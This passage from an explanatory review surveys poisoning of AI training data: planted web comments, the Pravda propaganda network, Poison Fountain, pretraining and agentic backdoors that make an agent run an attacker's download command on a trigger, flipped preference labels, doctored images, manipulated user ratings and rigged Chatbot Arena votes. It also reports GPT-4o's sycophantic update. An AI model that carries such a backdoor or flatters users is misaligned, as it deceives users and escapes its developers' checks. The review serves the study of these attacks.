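Neither defence works for a general web crawl, which has no trusted original to compare against and no moderators. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how much an outsider could add to such a crawl by posting comments. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies and processed the pages as a developer would. The planted text survived conversion to plain text on 71.9 per cent of the pages, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters for language and quality:

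0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

For comparison, pages that kept their original comments passed the same filters 7.2 per cent of the time. Most of the losses therefore came from filters rejecting the whole page, whether or not its comments were planted. Text in advertisements, the other route studied, could not enter the dataset because it loads after the crawler has copied the page.

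The paper points out that 0.13 per cent of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of one open training set. To reach 0.13 per cent, though, an attacker would have to try to alter every page in the crawl. An attacker who wants only 250 planted pages in the final set would have to try roughly 190,000. The real number is probably higher, since a saved copy of a page doesn't show all of a site's defences against spam. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. About two thirds of planted claims survived such rewriting, but cruder attacks, such as strings of gibberish, did not.

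### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual language model, reports that the French agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024 and that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. The monitoring company NewsGuard, cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), says the articles come from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

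Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. The Decoder cites traffic data that put one site below 1,000 visitors a day, which is one reason to suspect that the network writes for crawlers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, named the tactic "LLM grooming", but in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* it calls this only a potential intent. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab is more confident, and its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls the network almost certainly an attempt to shape the answers of certain language models.

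The same audit found the network's content in Common Crawl, so at least one major crawler collected it. Outsiders can check this because Common Crawl is public, but they can't search a company's private crawl. Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* describes a search of 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 of the network's domains, which took 1,482 hours of processor time. Wikipedia is another possible route into training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A link doesn't add the linked article to a training set, but a Wikipedia sentence that relies on the article may be included.

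A developer can filter out the network's domains, as TildeOpen's developer did. But the network mostly copies from other publishers, so the same claims can still enter the training data through other sites. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual successor, two public training sets made from Common Crawl. In *SWARM* (2026), Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues used trained coders to judge 2,183 search results in nine languages. They found that a list of known propaganda sites missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda narratives, partly because mainstream sites also carried those narratives. The copying also makes it hard to trace a model's false claim to the network, because the model could have learned it from the original publisher.

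### Retrieved text and learned text

Much of the alarm about the Pravda network comes from tests of chatbots. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread, and reported that a third of the answers repeated the falsehoods. Many chatbots search the web while composing an answer, so they can repeat a Pravda article they find without having been trained on it. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) nonetheless attributed NewsGuard's results to articles entering the training data.

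*DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) reported that in June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search results included the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Members of a Reddit forum for misleading AI had been spreading a story that JD Vance had died of the disease. DuckDuckGo uses other companies' models to summarise its search results, so the false posts could reach the answer without changing any model's weights.

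In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) gave four chatbots 13 prompts, sent from Manchester and Bern, about Kremlin-linked narratives. According to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked sites. Alyukov and colleagues attribute these references to data voids, topics on which a search finds few reliable sources. Maristany de las Casas (2025) also discusses data voids as a target for hostile states in *Talking points*, an investigation of chatbots that cite Russian state media. Both chatbot tests were small and used different prompts, so the difference between 33 and 5 per cent doesn't show that the problem shrank.

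A test for learned falsehoods would have to turn off web search, compare models trained before and after the articles appeared, and rule out other publishers of the same claim. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) comes closer to such a test, but for malicious web addresses. It collected those produced by four language models from three companies and found 2,029 malicious domains common to all four. The paper attributes this overlap to the companies' separate crawls having picked up the same scam sites. That explanation is plausible, but the overlap between outputs is the only evidence for it.

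### Poison Fountain

Unlike the Pravda network, which copies existing claims, Poison Fountain generates new errors on demand. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) described its launch in January 2026. Participating website owners hide links to the project's data in their pages for crawlers to follow. The project's stated aim is "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

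Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 responses from the project's feed and checked 322 by hand. They found at least one defect, such as reversed program logic or an invented fact, in 68 per cent of those they checked. They could identify no error in the rest, although the feed was supposed to supply poisoned data.

Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 documents from the feed, all from the developer's own address. The one independent site that Zhang and colleagues checked didn't appear in the archive. The total number of documents from participants' pages is unknown and hard to establish, because the feed produces different text for every request, which leaves no fixed wording to search for. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected more.

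Text from a crawl still has to pass the developer's filters. Zhang and colleagues ran the feed's text, and other material for comparison, through three published filtering procedures:

| Material | Passes FineWeb's filters | Passes C4's | Passes DCLM's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

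The unfiltered pages do badly partly because only 28 per cent are in English. Poison Fountain's text mostly imitates technical documentation, and the filters remove it because of features of that format, without checking whether it is true. Its code passed a filter for programming data 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 95.0 per cent for ordinary code from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The data for that filter comes from code repositories, so the result matters only if somebody uploads the poisoned code to one.

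Zhang and colleagues found one page of garbled text generated by Nepenthes among more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a released training set. Nepenthes, a program from January 2025, traps crawlers in an endless maze of machine-generated pages, mainly to waste their time. The researchers could not have found Poison Fountain's output in the same data, because that version of FineWeb ends in June 2025. They trained no models on either tool's output, so the effect of that output on a model remains untested.

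### Nightshade

The evidence on supply is even weaker for Nightshade, the tool that adds a faint misleading pattern to a picture. Zhang and colleagues cite a figure of 250,000 downloads in the five days after its release in January 2024, but this doesn't measure how many pictures were altered, since many people may have tried the tool once or never used it. They also found that most Reddit posts about image-altering, data-poisoning and crawler-trapping tools only discussed the tools.

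Neither figure measures how many altered pictures crawlers have collected. Counting them would be difficult because the changes are meant to be hard to notice. Content hashes do not protect against these changes, because the artist alters the picture before anyone lists its address, so the hash matches the altered version.

More is known about the effect on models. Nightshade's creators reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produces for a given prompt. Later studies, which Zhang and colleagues also cite, found that such protective changes become less effective when whoever trains the model adapts to them or simply enlarges the pictures first. Researchers chose the training pictures themselves in these experiments, so the results don't show what happens when a commercial developer's crawler collects a few altered paintings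 among a billion other images.

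## Training experiments with altered documents and altered preference labels

Nightshade reports results from models that researchers trained on pictures they had altered themselves. Other researchers have run the same kind of experiment with text and preference labels. They corrupt a known part of a training set, train a model on it, and usually train a second model on clean data for comparison. This isolates the effect of the altered records but does not show how an attacker would get them into the training set.

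### 250 documents in pretraining

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, from October 2025, tests whether a larger training set dilutes planted documents. Earlier pretraining experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1 per cent, which is an enormous amount for a large model. The researchers instead kept the number of documents fixed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens per parameter. The largest model therefore read 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 altered documents through the text at random. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and some runs on half or double the usual amount of text.

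The researchers chose a simple behaviour that they could measure during pretraining. Each altered document began as ordinary text, continued with a trigger, and ended in random tokens. A model with the backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

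The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The effect was about the same across sizes, even though the 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers trained Pythia, a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the altered share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Success depended on how many altered documents the model had seen, and hardly at all on how much clean text came between them. Packing many altered documents into one training step made each less effective. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that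 depended on how they had planted it.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, and the same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The experiment's design helped the attack, because the added clean examples were all harmless instructions and the number of refusals always matched the number of altered examples. The result therefore fits the earlier calculation in which the attacker supplies all the evidence about a trigger that appears in no honest record.

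Producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn and of limited use to an attacker. The researchers also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the fine-tuning and preference training that a developer would do before release.

### A backdoor that appears after fine-tuning

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, from October 2026, follows a more dangerous behaviour through all of these stages. The attack targets an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer, and aims to make it download and run a program from the attacker's server when the trigger appears. The researchers trained three models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1 per cent came from altered documents. They then put each model through clean supervised fine-tuning, clean DPO, and reinforcement learning on command-line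 tasks that a program graded.

They compared two triggers. The first is a string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it. The second is any file path that contains a particular company's name, which a user at that company might type in the course of normal work. They tested each agent on about 1,000 prompts with 32 attempts at each, and counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one attempt contained the command. These are the averages of three runs for the largest model, with 0.1 per cent of the text altered:

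| Trigger | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare punctuation | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Company name in a file path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

Counting single attempts, the final rates are 1.8 and 50.9 per cent.

In one of the runs with rare punctuation, the attack worked on 0.2 per cent of prompts after pretraining and on 22.5 per cent after fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning data was clean. The researchers explain that a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned the chat format in which they test it. Fine-tuning teaches it this format and how to answer requests with commands, and the association from the planted documents then affects which command it gives. This explanation does not cover every run, because with the file-path trigger, one of the three largest models produced the command on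 85 per cent of prompts before any fine-tuning.

A developer who tests only the pretrained model could therefore find nothing wrong and still release a compromised agent. Ordinary quality tests would not reveal the tampering either. The altered models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5 per cent on a set of standard benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3 per cent. On a separate set of command-line prompts without the trigger, no altered agent produced the attacker's command.

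The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the planted documents. Some imitated chat transcripts in which an assistant answers the trigger with the command. Others stated in ordinary prose, like a manual or forum answer, that the trigger calls for the command. With the file-path trigger, the final success rate in the largest model was 92.7 per cent for the prose statements and 3.2 per cent for the transcripts. The researchers suggest that the model learns a habit of response from transcripts and later training overwrites that habit, whereas it learns something closer to a fact from statements and later training never contradicts it. A filter that removes text resembling a chat would miss the prose statements, which were more effective.

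Larger models were also more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the average final success rate was 13.1 per cent for the smallest model, 51.9 per cent for the middle one and 92.7 per cent for the largest. But individual runs of the middle model ranged from 24 to 84 per cent, so these averages are rough.

These results required far more than 250 documents. At 0.1 per cent, there were about half a million. With 2,500 documents and the rare punctuation, the final rate for the largest model was 1.4 per cent in a single run. In five tests with 250 documents, covering the three sizes and both triggers, the agents never produced the command after fine-tuning. Part of the gap is due to length. These documents averaged about 200 tokens and the gibberish documents 1,680, so 2,500 of these contain only slightly more text than 250 gibberish documents. The remaining gap is large, probably because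 the agent has to learn one exact command and still produce it after three further stages of training.

### Early attacks on preference labels

Experiments on preference labels began with language models in 2023. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr planted a backdoor that works on any kind of harmful request. RankPoison selects the labels most worth flipping. Best-of-Venom, by Baumgartner and colleagues, attacks the sentiment a model expresses, and PoisonBench is a benchmark for attacks on preference training. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) followed with a study of DPO. A dash means that the later papers summarising an experiment give no share.

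| Experiment | What the attacker controlled | Share of preference data altered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, 2023 | Labels, plus a trigger in the prompt | 3–4% | The model complies with harmful requests when the trigger is present |
| RankPoison, 2023 | Which labels to flip | 5% in Kusaka and colleagues' later tests | Longer but less relevant answers |
| Best-of-Venom, 2024 | Whole preference records added to the dataset | — | More favourable or hostile answers about chosen entities |
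| PoisonBench, 2024 | Preference records with triggers | — | Backdoors succeed with several training methods, including DPO |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2025 | Labels, plus a trigger in the prompt | 0.5% if chosen carefully, 4–5% if chosen at random | The model gives harmful answers when the trigger is present |

The 0.5 per cent corresponds to about 212 of 42,537 comparisons in a public dataset from Anthropic. To choose them, Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a model on the clean labels with DPO and then gave each comparison a score:

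score = β log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − β log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) )

Here π is the probability the trained model gives to a response, π₀ is the probability before DPO, and β is the DPO setting mentioned earlier. A high score means training on the clean labels made the model strongly favour the chosen response. Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped the comparisons with the highest scores, because a training step changes the model most when the label contradicts its current prediction. For the same reason, the swapped label in the kettle example had about seven times the effect of the correct one.

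GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, flipping a random 0.5 per cent of labels gave Llama 2 7B an average rating of 2.26. Flipping a carefully chosen 0.5 per cent, about 212 labels, gave 3.42, almost exactly the rating from flipping a random 4 per cent, about 1,700 labels. At 0.1 per cent, choosing the labels carefully made no difference.

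An ordinary rater could not carry out this attack, because it requires a copy of the whole clean dataset and enough computing power to train a model on it. The attacker also has to know which model the developer will train, since the most influential comparisons differ between models. Among the top 0.5 per cent, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22 per cent, and Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. The 0.5 per cent figure therefore applies to an intruder or an employee with access to the dataset, while a group of colluding raters would need closer to 4 to 5 per cent.

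The attack was much harder without a trigger. Flipping a carefully chosen 25 per cent of the labels had about the same effect as flipping a random 50 per cent. On ordinary prompts, the false labels have to outweigh the honest ones, as in the Bradley-Terry calculation.

### Pictures that honest raters prefer

A contributor who cannot change the labels can still choose what the raters see. Duan and colleagues developed the BadReward attack for this situation. It exploits the part of a picture reward model that turns each picture into a list of numbers, called the encoder. Developers usually take a published encoder and leave it unchanged during training.

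Suppose an attacker wants an image generator to draw bald men whenever a prompt mentions a CEO. They take a good picture of a CEO with hair and alter it slightly until the encoder's output resembles its output for a bald CEO. No colour value changes by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. They submit this picture together with a visibly worse one. The raters choose the better picture, and the reward model learns to give baldness a high score in pictures of CEOs.

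Duan and colleagues tested this on two image generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with altered pairs making up 2 per cent of the preference data. They trained each generator with DPO and, separately, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that produces several outputs for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Three AI models judged whether the target concept appeared in the results, and the majority decided. The table gives the share of pictures that contained it, for five of the six goals:

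| Trigger and target | SDXL, clean | SDXL, DPO | SDXL, GRPO | SD 3.5, clean | SD 3.5, DPO | SD 3.5, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accident: blood | 3% | 52% | 61% | 5% | 41% | 93% |
| CEO: bald | 5% | 54% | 63% | 9% | 92% | 65% |
| Fruit: strawberry | 9% | 79% | 86% | 6% | 97% | 90% |
| Old: eyeglasses | 27% | 97% | 84% | 8% | 92% | 88% |
| Cat: anime style | 4% | 83% | 53% | 0% | 16% | 2% |

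DPO reached the highest rate, 96.88 per cent, on both generators. On prompts without a trigger, two standard measures of picture quality changed by less than 1 per cent.

The anime cat attack failed on Stable Diffusion 3.5, probably because the clean generator never produced an anime cat in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning can only reward images the model already produces sometimes. DPO trains directly on the preferred picture and did slightly better, but it also seems limited by what the generator can produce.

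Duan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning amplifies a small fault in the reward model by applying the same faulty scores repeatedly. The attack can work without this amplification, since DPO, which has no such loop, gave the higher rate in 8 of the 12 comparisons between the two methods.

The training runs simulated the raters' choices. To test whether real people would choose the same way, Duan and colleagues showed each of 120 pairs to three annotators. The doctored picture won in 92 per cent of pairs, and the annotators flagged fewer than 1 per cent of the doctored pictures as suspicious. Duan and colleagues call this evidence direct but limited, because the study was small. Individual annotators chose the doctored picture between 78 and 89 per cent of the time, so a developer who collects only one judgment per pair would record some labels that work against the attacker.

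### Corrupting fine-tuning and preference data together

All the preference attacks above assume the earlier stages were clean. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrupted both fine-tuning and preference data in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They used Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, another family of open models. Their trigger was an ordinary sentence added to the end of a request, and their goal was again to make the model comply with harmful requests. The fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse. Percentages for the fine-tuning stage are shares of those 4,500.

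Altering 2 per cent of the refusals, or 90 examples, was enough to make a fine-tuned model comply with over 90 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Later preference training on clean data reduced that rate to nearly zero, with either DPO or PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common method for RLHF). Duan and colleagues saw a similar decline in an image generator. A developer who tested the finished model would conclude that the attack had failed.

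The backdoor was weaker but had not disappeared, because altered preference data could bring it back. These are results for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, with DPO:

| Refusals altered in fine-tuning | Preference pairs altered | Harmful requests with the trigger that the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

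Sanderson and colleagues treat altering 1.5 per cent of preference pairs as the same amount of tampering as altering 0.5 per cent of refusals and 1 per cent of preference pairs. They conclude that an attacker does better by dividing their effort. However, the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. Half a per cent of the refusals is about 22 examples. The preference pairs come from the same public dataset that Pathmanathan and colleagues used, so if the study used all 42,537 of them, half a per cent is about 210 pairs. The split attack would then require about 450 altered records, fewer than the 640 needed to attack preference pairs alone. Splitting the attack raises its success rate modestly, from 92.8 to 100 per cent.

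In the PPO experiments, flipping up to 5 per cent of the preference labels had almost no effect by itself, and altering the fine-tuning data before clean PPO also had almost none. Doing both produced a working backdoor in the larger models, but not in Qwen3 1.7B. The anime cat suggests this may be because fine-tuning makes the model produce some harmful answers after the trigger, which the corrupted reward model can then reinforce.

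Rando and Tramèr also used PPO for their backdoor, which Pathmanathan and colleagues report needed only 3 to 4 per cent of the preference data to be altered. The two studies used different models and training setups, so neither percentage is a general threshold for PPO.

Sanderson and colleagues also considered two attackers who do not know about each other and use different triggers. Neither attack strengthened the other. With DPO, each trigger had its own effect, and the trigger from the preference data dominated when a prompt contained both. The combined attack therefore depends on someone with access to both datasets, such as an employee of a vendor that supplies both. Clean DPO between altered fine-tuning and PPO with corrupted labels largely suppressed the backdoor, and PPO did not restore it. However, a backdoor planted during DPO persisted through PPO with corrupted labels.

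### Rewards checked by rules

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their tests because, in its original form, it has no preference labels for an attacker to corrupt. Instead, the model produces several answers, a fixed rule checks each one (as in the earlier example of counting fifty words), and training favours the answers that pass.

The protection comes from the rule, not from GRPO. Duan and colleagues used GRPO with a reward model trained on doctored preference pairs, and one of their attacks succeeded 93 per cent of the time. Rules can also replace raters only on tasks that a rule can score, which excludes judging which explanation of limescale is clearer.

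Attackers can also corrupt training that uses rules. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied GRPO in a decentralised setting, where many participants' machines generate the answers. As Sanderson and colleagues summarise it, untrusted contributors can poison such training. A rule checks only what it was written to check, so a fifty-word answer that praises Brand K passes the word count and becomes an example to imitate. Sanderson and colleagues reply that this falls outside their assumptions because they consider a single developer who trusts whoever runs the computers. The disagreement is therefore about who supplies the answers. A developer who generates them on their own machines avoids this attack.

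In the agent experiment, rule-based grading did not remove a backdoor from an earlier stage either. A program graded the tasks in the final stage, and the largest model's success rate with the file-path trigger was 91.3 per cent before that stage and 92.7 per cent after it.

### A bias that comes with better answers

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes how preference training can also distort a model without an outside attacker. Developers usually ask raters to compare answers from the model they are training, and each label records which answer the rater preferred but not why. Suppose the household assistant's clearest answers happen to recommend Brand K. Raters choose them for their clarity, the reward model learns to value both clarity and Brand K, and further training makes both more common in the assistant's answers.

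Hahm and colleagues deliberately trained a model with 7 billion parameters so that its good answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its poor ones did not. When two answers were otherwise similar, the rater, GPT-4.1, chose the one without the word 79 per cent of the time. Even so, preference training with either PPO or DPO raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19.4 per cent to 100 per cent. Human raters who compared the same kind of answers also mostly chose those with the word.

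A milder procedure, in which the model writes 16 answers and a reward model picks the best, amplified nine other biases, including brand promotion and sexism. Even a slight link between bias and quality was enough to amplify the bias, but it did not grow when biased and unbiased answers were equally good. A reward model trained on other data did not prevent the amplification, because the biased answers really were better.

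The raters are honest and the labels are accurate, so this is not tampering in the sense of deliberate alteration, despite the paper's title. An attacker could still exploit it by planting the link in the fine-tuning data, without having to influence the raters. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces such links strongly enough to matter.

### Percentages, counts and frontier models

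Researchers cannot tell from a single fixed dataset whether the percentage or the number of altered records matters, so some of these studies report the percentage and others the number. Pathmanathan and colleagues' random attack needed at least 4 per cent of 42,537 comparisons, or about 1,700. In a dataset of a million comparisons, the same attack might need 40,000 altered labels or still only 1,700. The experiment with 250 documents varied the size of the dataset for both pretraining and fine-tuning, but none of the preference experiments above did.

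How much the share of altered records matters probably depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. Honest records do little to weaken an attack that uses a rare trigger. The share should matter more when the attacker wants to change answers to ordinary questions, because every honest record on the same subject counteracts the attack.

Even with a trigger, a count may not be enough to predict success. Three runs of the agent experiment used the rare punctuation and 50,000 altered documents each:

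| Parameters | Training tokens | Altered share | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The largest model did not have the highest rate, though it should have if only the count mattered and larger models were more vulnerable. Each figure comes from a single run, however, and repeated runs in the same study differed by as much as 16 percentage points with this trigger. The table therefore does not refute the near-constant number, but it does show that researchers have not yet established one for this behaviour.

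Frontier models are far larger than the models in any of these experiments. Pathmanathan and colleagues, Sanderson and colleagues, and Hahm and colleagues trained language models with at most 8 billion parameters. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* extrapolates from three model sizes to predict that production models will be at least as vulnerable as its own, because attack success rose with every increase in size. Developers of frontier models also add stages that the experiment left out, such as training on selected high-quality text after pretraining, and nobody knows whether a backdoor would survive that training.

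The behaviours were also simple. The agents learned to reproduce one fixed command, which a developer could look for before it runs. A coding agent that hides a different flaw in each program would be harder to catch, and the researchers list this among the attacks they have not tested.

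## Experiments with user ratings and public votes

The attackers in those experiments could add or change training records. A customer of the household assistant has much less access. She can only type a prompt, read the answer, and rate it or reply. Her rating can change the model only if the developer trains on it.

### From a rating to a training example

A thumbs-up produces a record of the prompt, the answer and the rating. The record has no rejected answer for comparison, so DPO cannot use it directly. A related method, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), can use it because it trains on individual ratings, making answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely. A developer can also turn ratings into a score for reinforcement learning and combine it with other scores.

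A follow-up message has to be interpreted before a model can learn from it. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) have a language model split each message into separate points and compare each point with the original request. The correction of a factual error applies to every good answer, so the model learns it as default behaviour. A wish for an analogy from the kitchen is optional, so the model learns to apply it only where it fits. The model learns nothing from an unrelated request for a poem. Much real feedback is personal. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model sort corrections and complaints from real conversations. It judged that 47.9 per cent should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The rest included requests such as making a pasta recipe vegan.

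### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI has confirmed that it trains on ratings. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal, which, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept the flattery in check. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

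No attacker was involved. The episode is evidence that ratings were part of a widely used model's training, but it doesn't show how much they changed the model. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the same update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

Before release, OpenAI also tested the update on a small group of users, looking at their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the model. These results were good, as were most of the automated tests. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Because OpenAI used user reactions in both training and testing, an attacker with enough accounts could bias the training data and also one of the tests meant to catch the effects. OpenAI has since promised tests for sycophancy, more weight on long-term satisfaction, and a rule that concerns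 about behaviour can block a release even when the metrics are good.

### Planting false claims with ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what a user could do deliberately through prompts and ratings. Their simulated attacker cannot write the answers or touch the training data, so the attacker has to get the model to produce the false statement. The attacker writes prompts that make a true and a false answer about equally likely, then rewards the false one. If the model were already certain to give the false answer, rewarding it would teach the model very little.

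GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43 per cent of attempts with such prompts. This shows that a much stronger model will also supply the material, but the researchers did not train GPT-5 on the ratings. They trained two open models with 7 billion parameters, Zephyr and Qwen 2.5, and report mainly on Zephyr. The main experiments used KTO and 2,000 training records, of which 200 came from the attacker and the rest from a public feedback dataset. The researchers then asked the model about the planted content, both with two options to choose from and as an open question:

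| Planted content | Chosen from two options | Given in answer to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the attacker's prompts | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 80.7% | No clear effect |
| An insecure setting in program code | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the invented animal 5 per cent of the time and the false news 34 per cent. The 53 per cent for code is close to chance, so the 60 per cent of open answers is better evidence. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can more easily strengthen an existing habit, such as a common programming shortcut, than make the model assert something new. Even with 5,000 attack ratings in a set of 10,000, the planted content appeared in only 16 per cent of open answers. Their claim that a single user can change a model for everyone is therefore best supported for code.

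The attack's success also depended on the training method. With DPO, the rates for the invented animal were 11 per cent with two options and 5 per cent in open answers. The 11 per cent is far below the 51 or 65 per cent with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects of the two methods comparable.

Honest ratings did surprisingly little to weaken the attack. In the financial news experiment, 100 attack ratings had a measurable effect, and success was still 73 per cent when the researchers mixed in 10,000 ordinary ratings. They suggest that the ordinary ratings don't counteract the false claim because they concern other subjects. As with the 250 documents, the number of attack ratings mattered more than their share of the total. However, the experiment did not include ratings that opposed the false news, whereas a real assistant's users do ask about the stock market and some would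 give that news a thumbs-down.

An earlier attack requires no ratings from the user. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, assume that the developer reuses customers' prompts in RLHF and scores the new answers with its own reward model. The attacker submits prompts that lead to toxic answers that the reward model scores highly. When these prompts made up 1 per cent of the data, the model's toxicity score rose to as much as twice its previous level in the presence of a trigger word. They conclude that such an attack is "potentially inevitable" wherever developers train on user prompts. That claim goes further than their result, because a doubled toxicity score can still be low.

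In both studies, the researchers decided what went into training. In its two accounts, OpenAI does not disclose how it filters ratings, how many it uses or how much weight it gives them compared with other signals. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they cannot evaluate. The 73 per cent result comes from one small model and one dataset, and without this information nobody outside the companies can convert it into a success rate against ChatGPT or Claude.

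### Rigging votes on Chatbot Arena

Public leaderboards collect human feedback more openly. On Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one before the site reveals their names. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and ranks the language models by the resulting scores. Hiding the names until after the vote should stop visitors from just supporting a favourite.

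*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and four universities, found that voters can identify the models behind anonymous answers. The simplest way is to ask the model who it is, but Chatbot Arena discards votes if an answer names the model. The researchers instead trained a simple classifier on the words in each model's answers to chosen prompts. It recognised most of the 22 models tested with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Maths questions and prompts in languages other than English worked especially well.

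They then added false votes to a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker votes only when the classifier detects the target model, so most comparisons are wasted:

| Change in the target's rank | False votes | Comparisons the attacker must request |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

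Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to use comparisons that would otherwise be wasted because the target model does not appear in them. The Bradley-Terry model estimates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's ranking. If the model just above the target has often faced model X, a false vote against X slightly lowers that rival's score. In a simulation in which the attacker knew every model's identity, 20,000 votes chosen this way raised a model by about ten places on average. That is about 2,000 votes per place, although they write that hundreds of votes can improve a ranking. The same number of comparisons gained about four places if the attacker voted only for the target. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, where the attacker had to identify them with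 a classifier, the average gain was three to five places.

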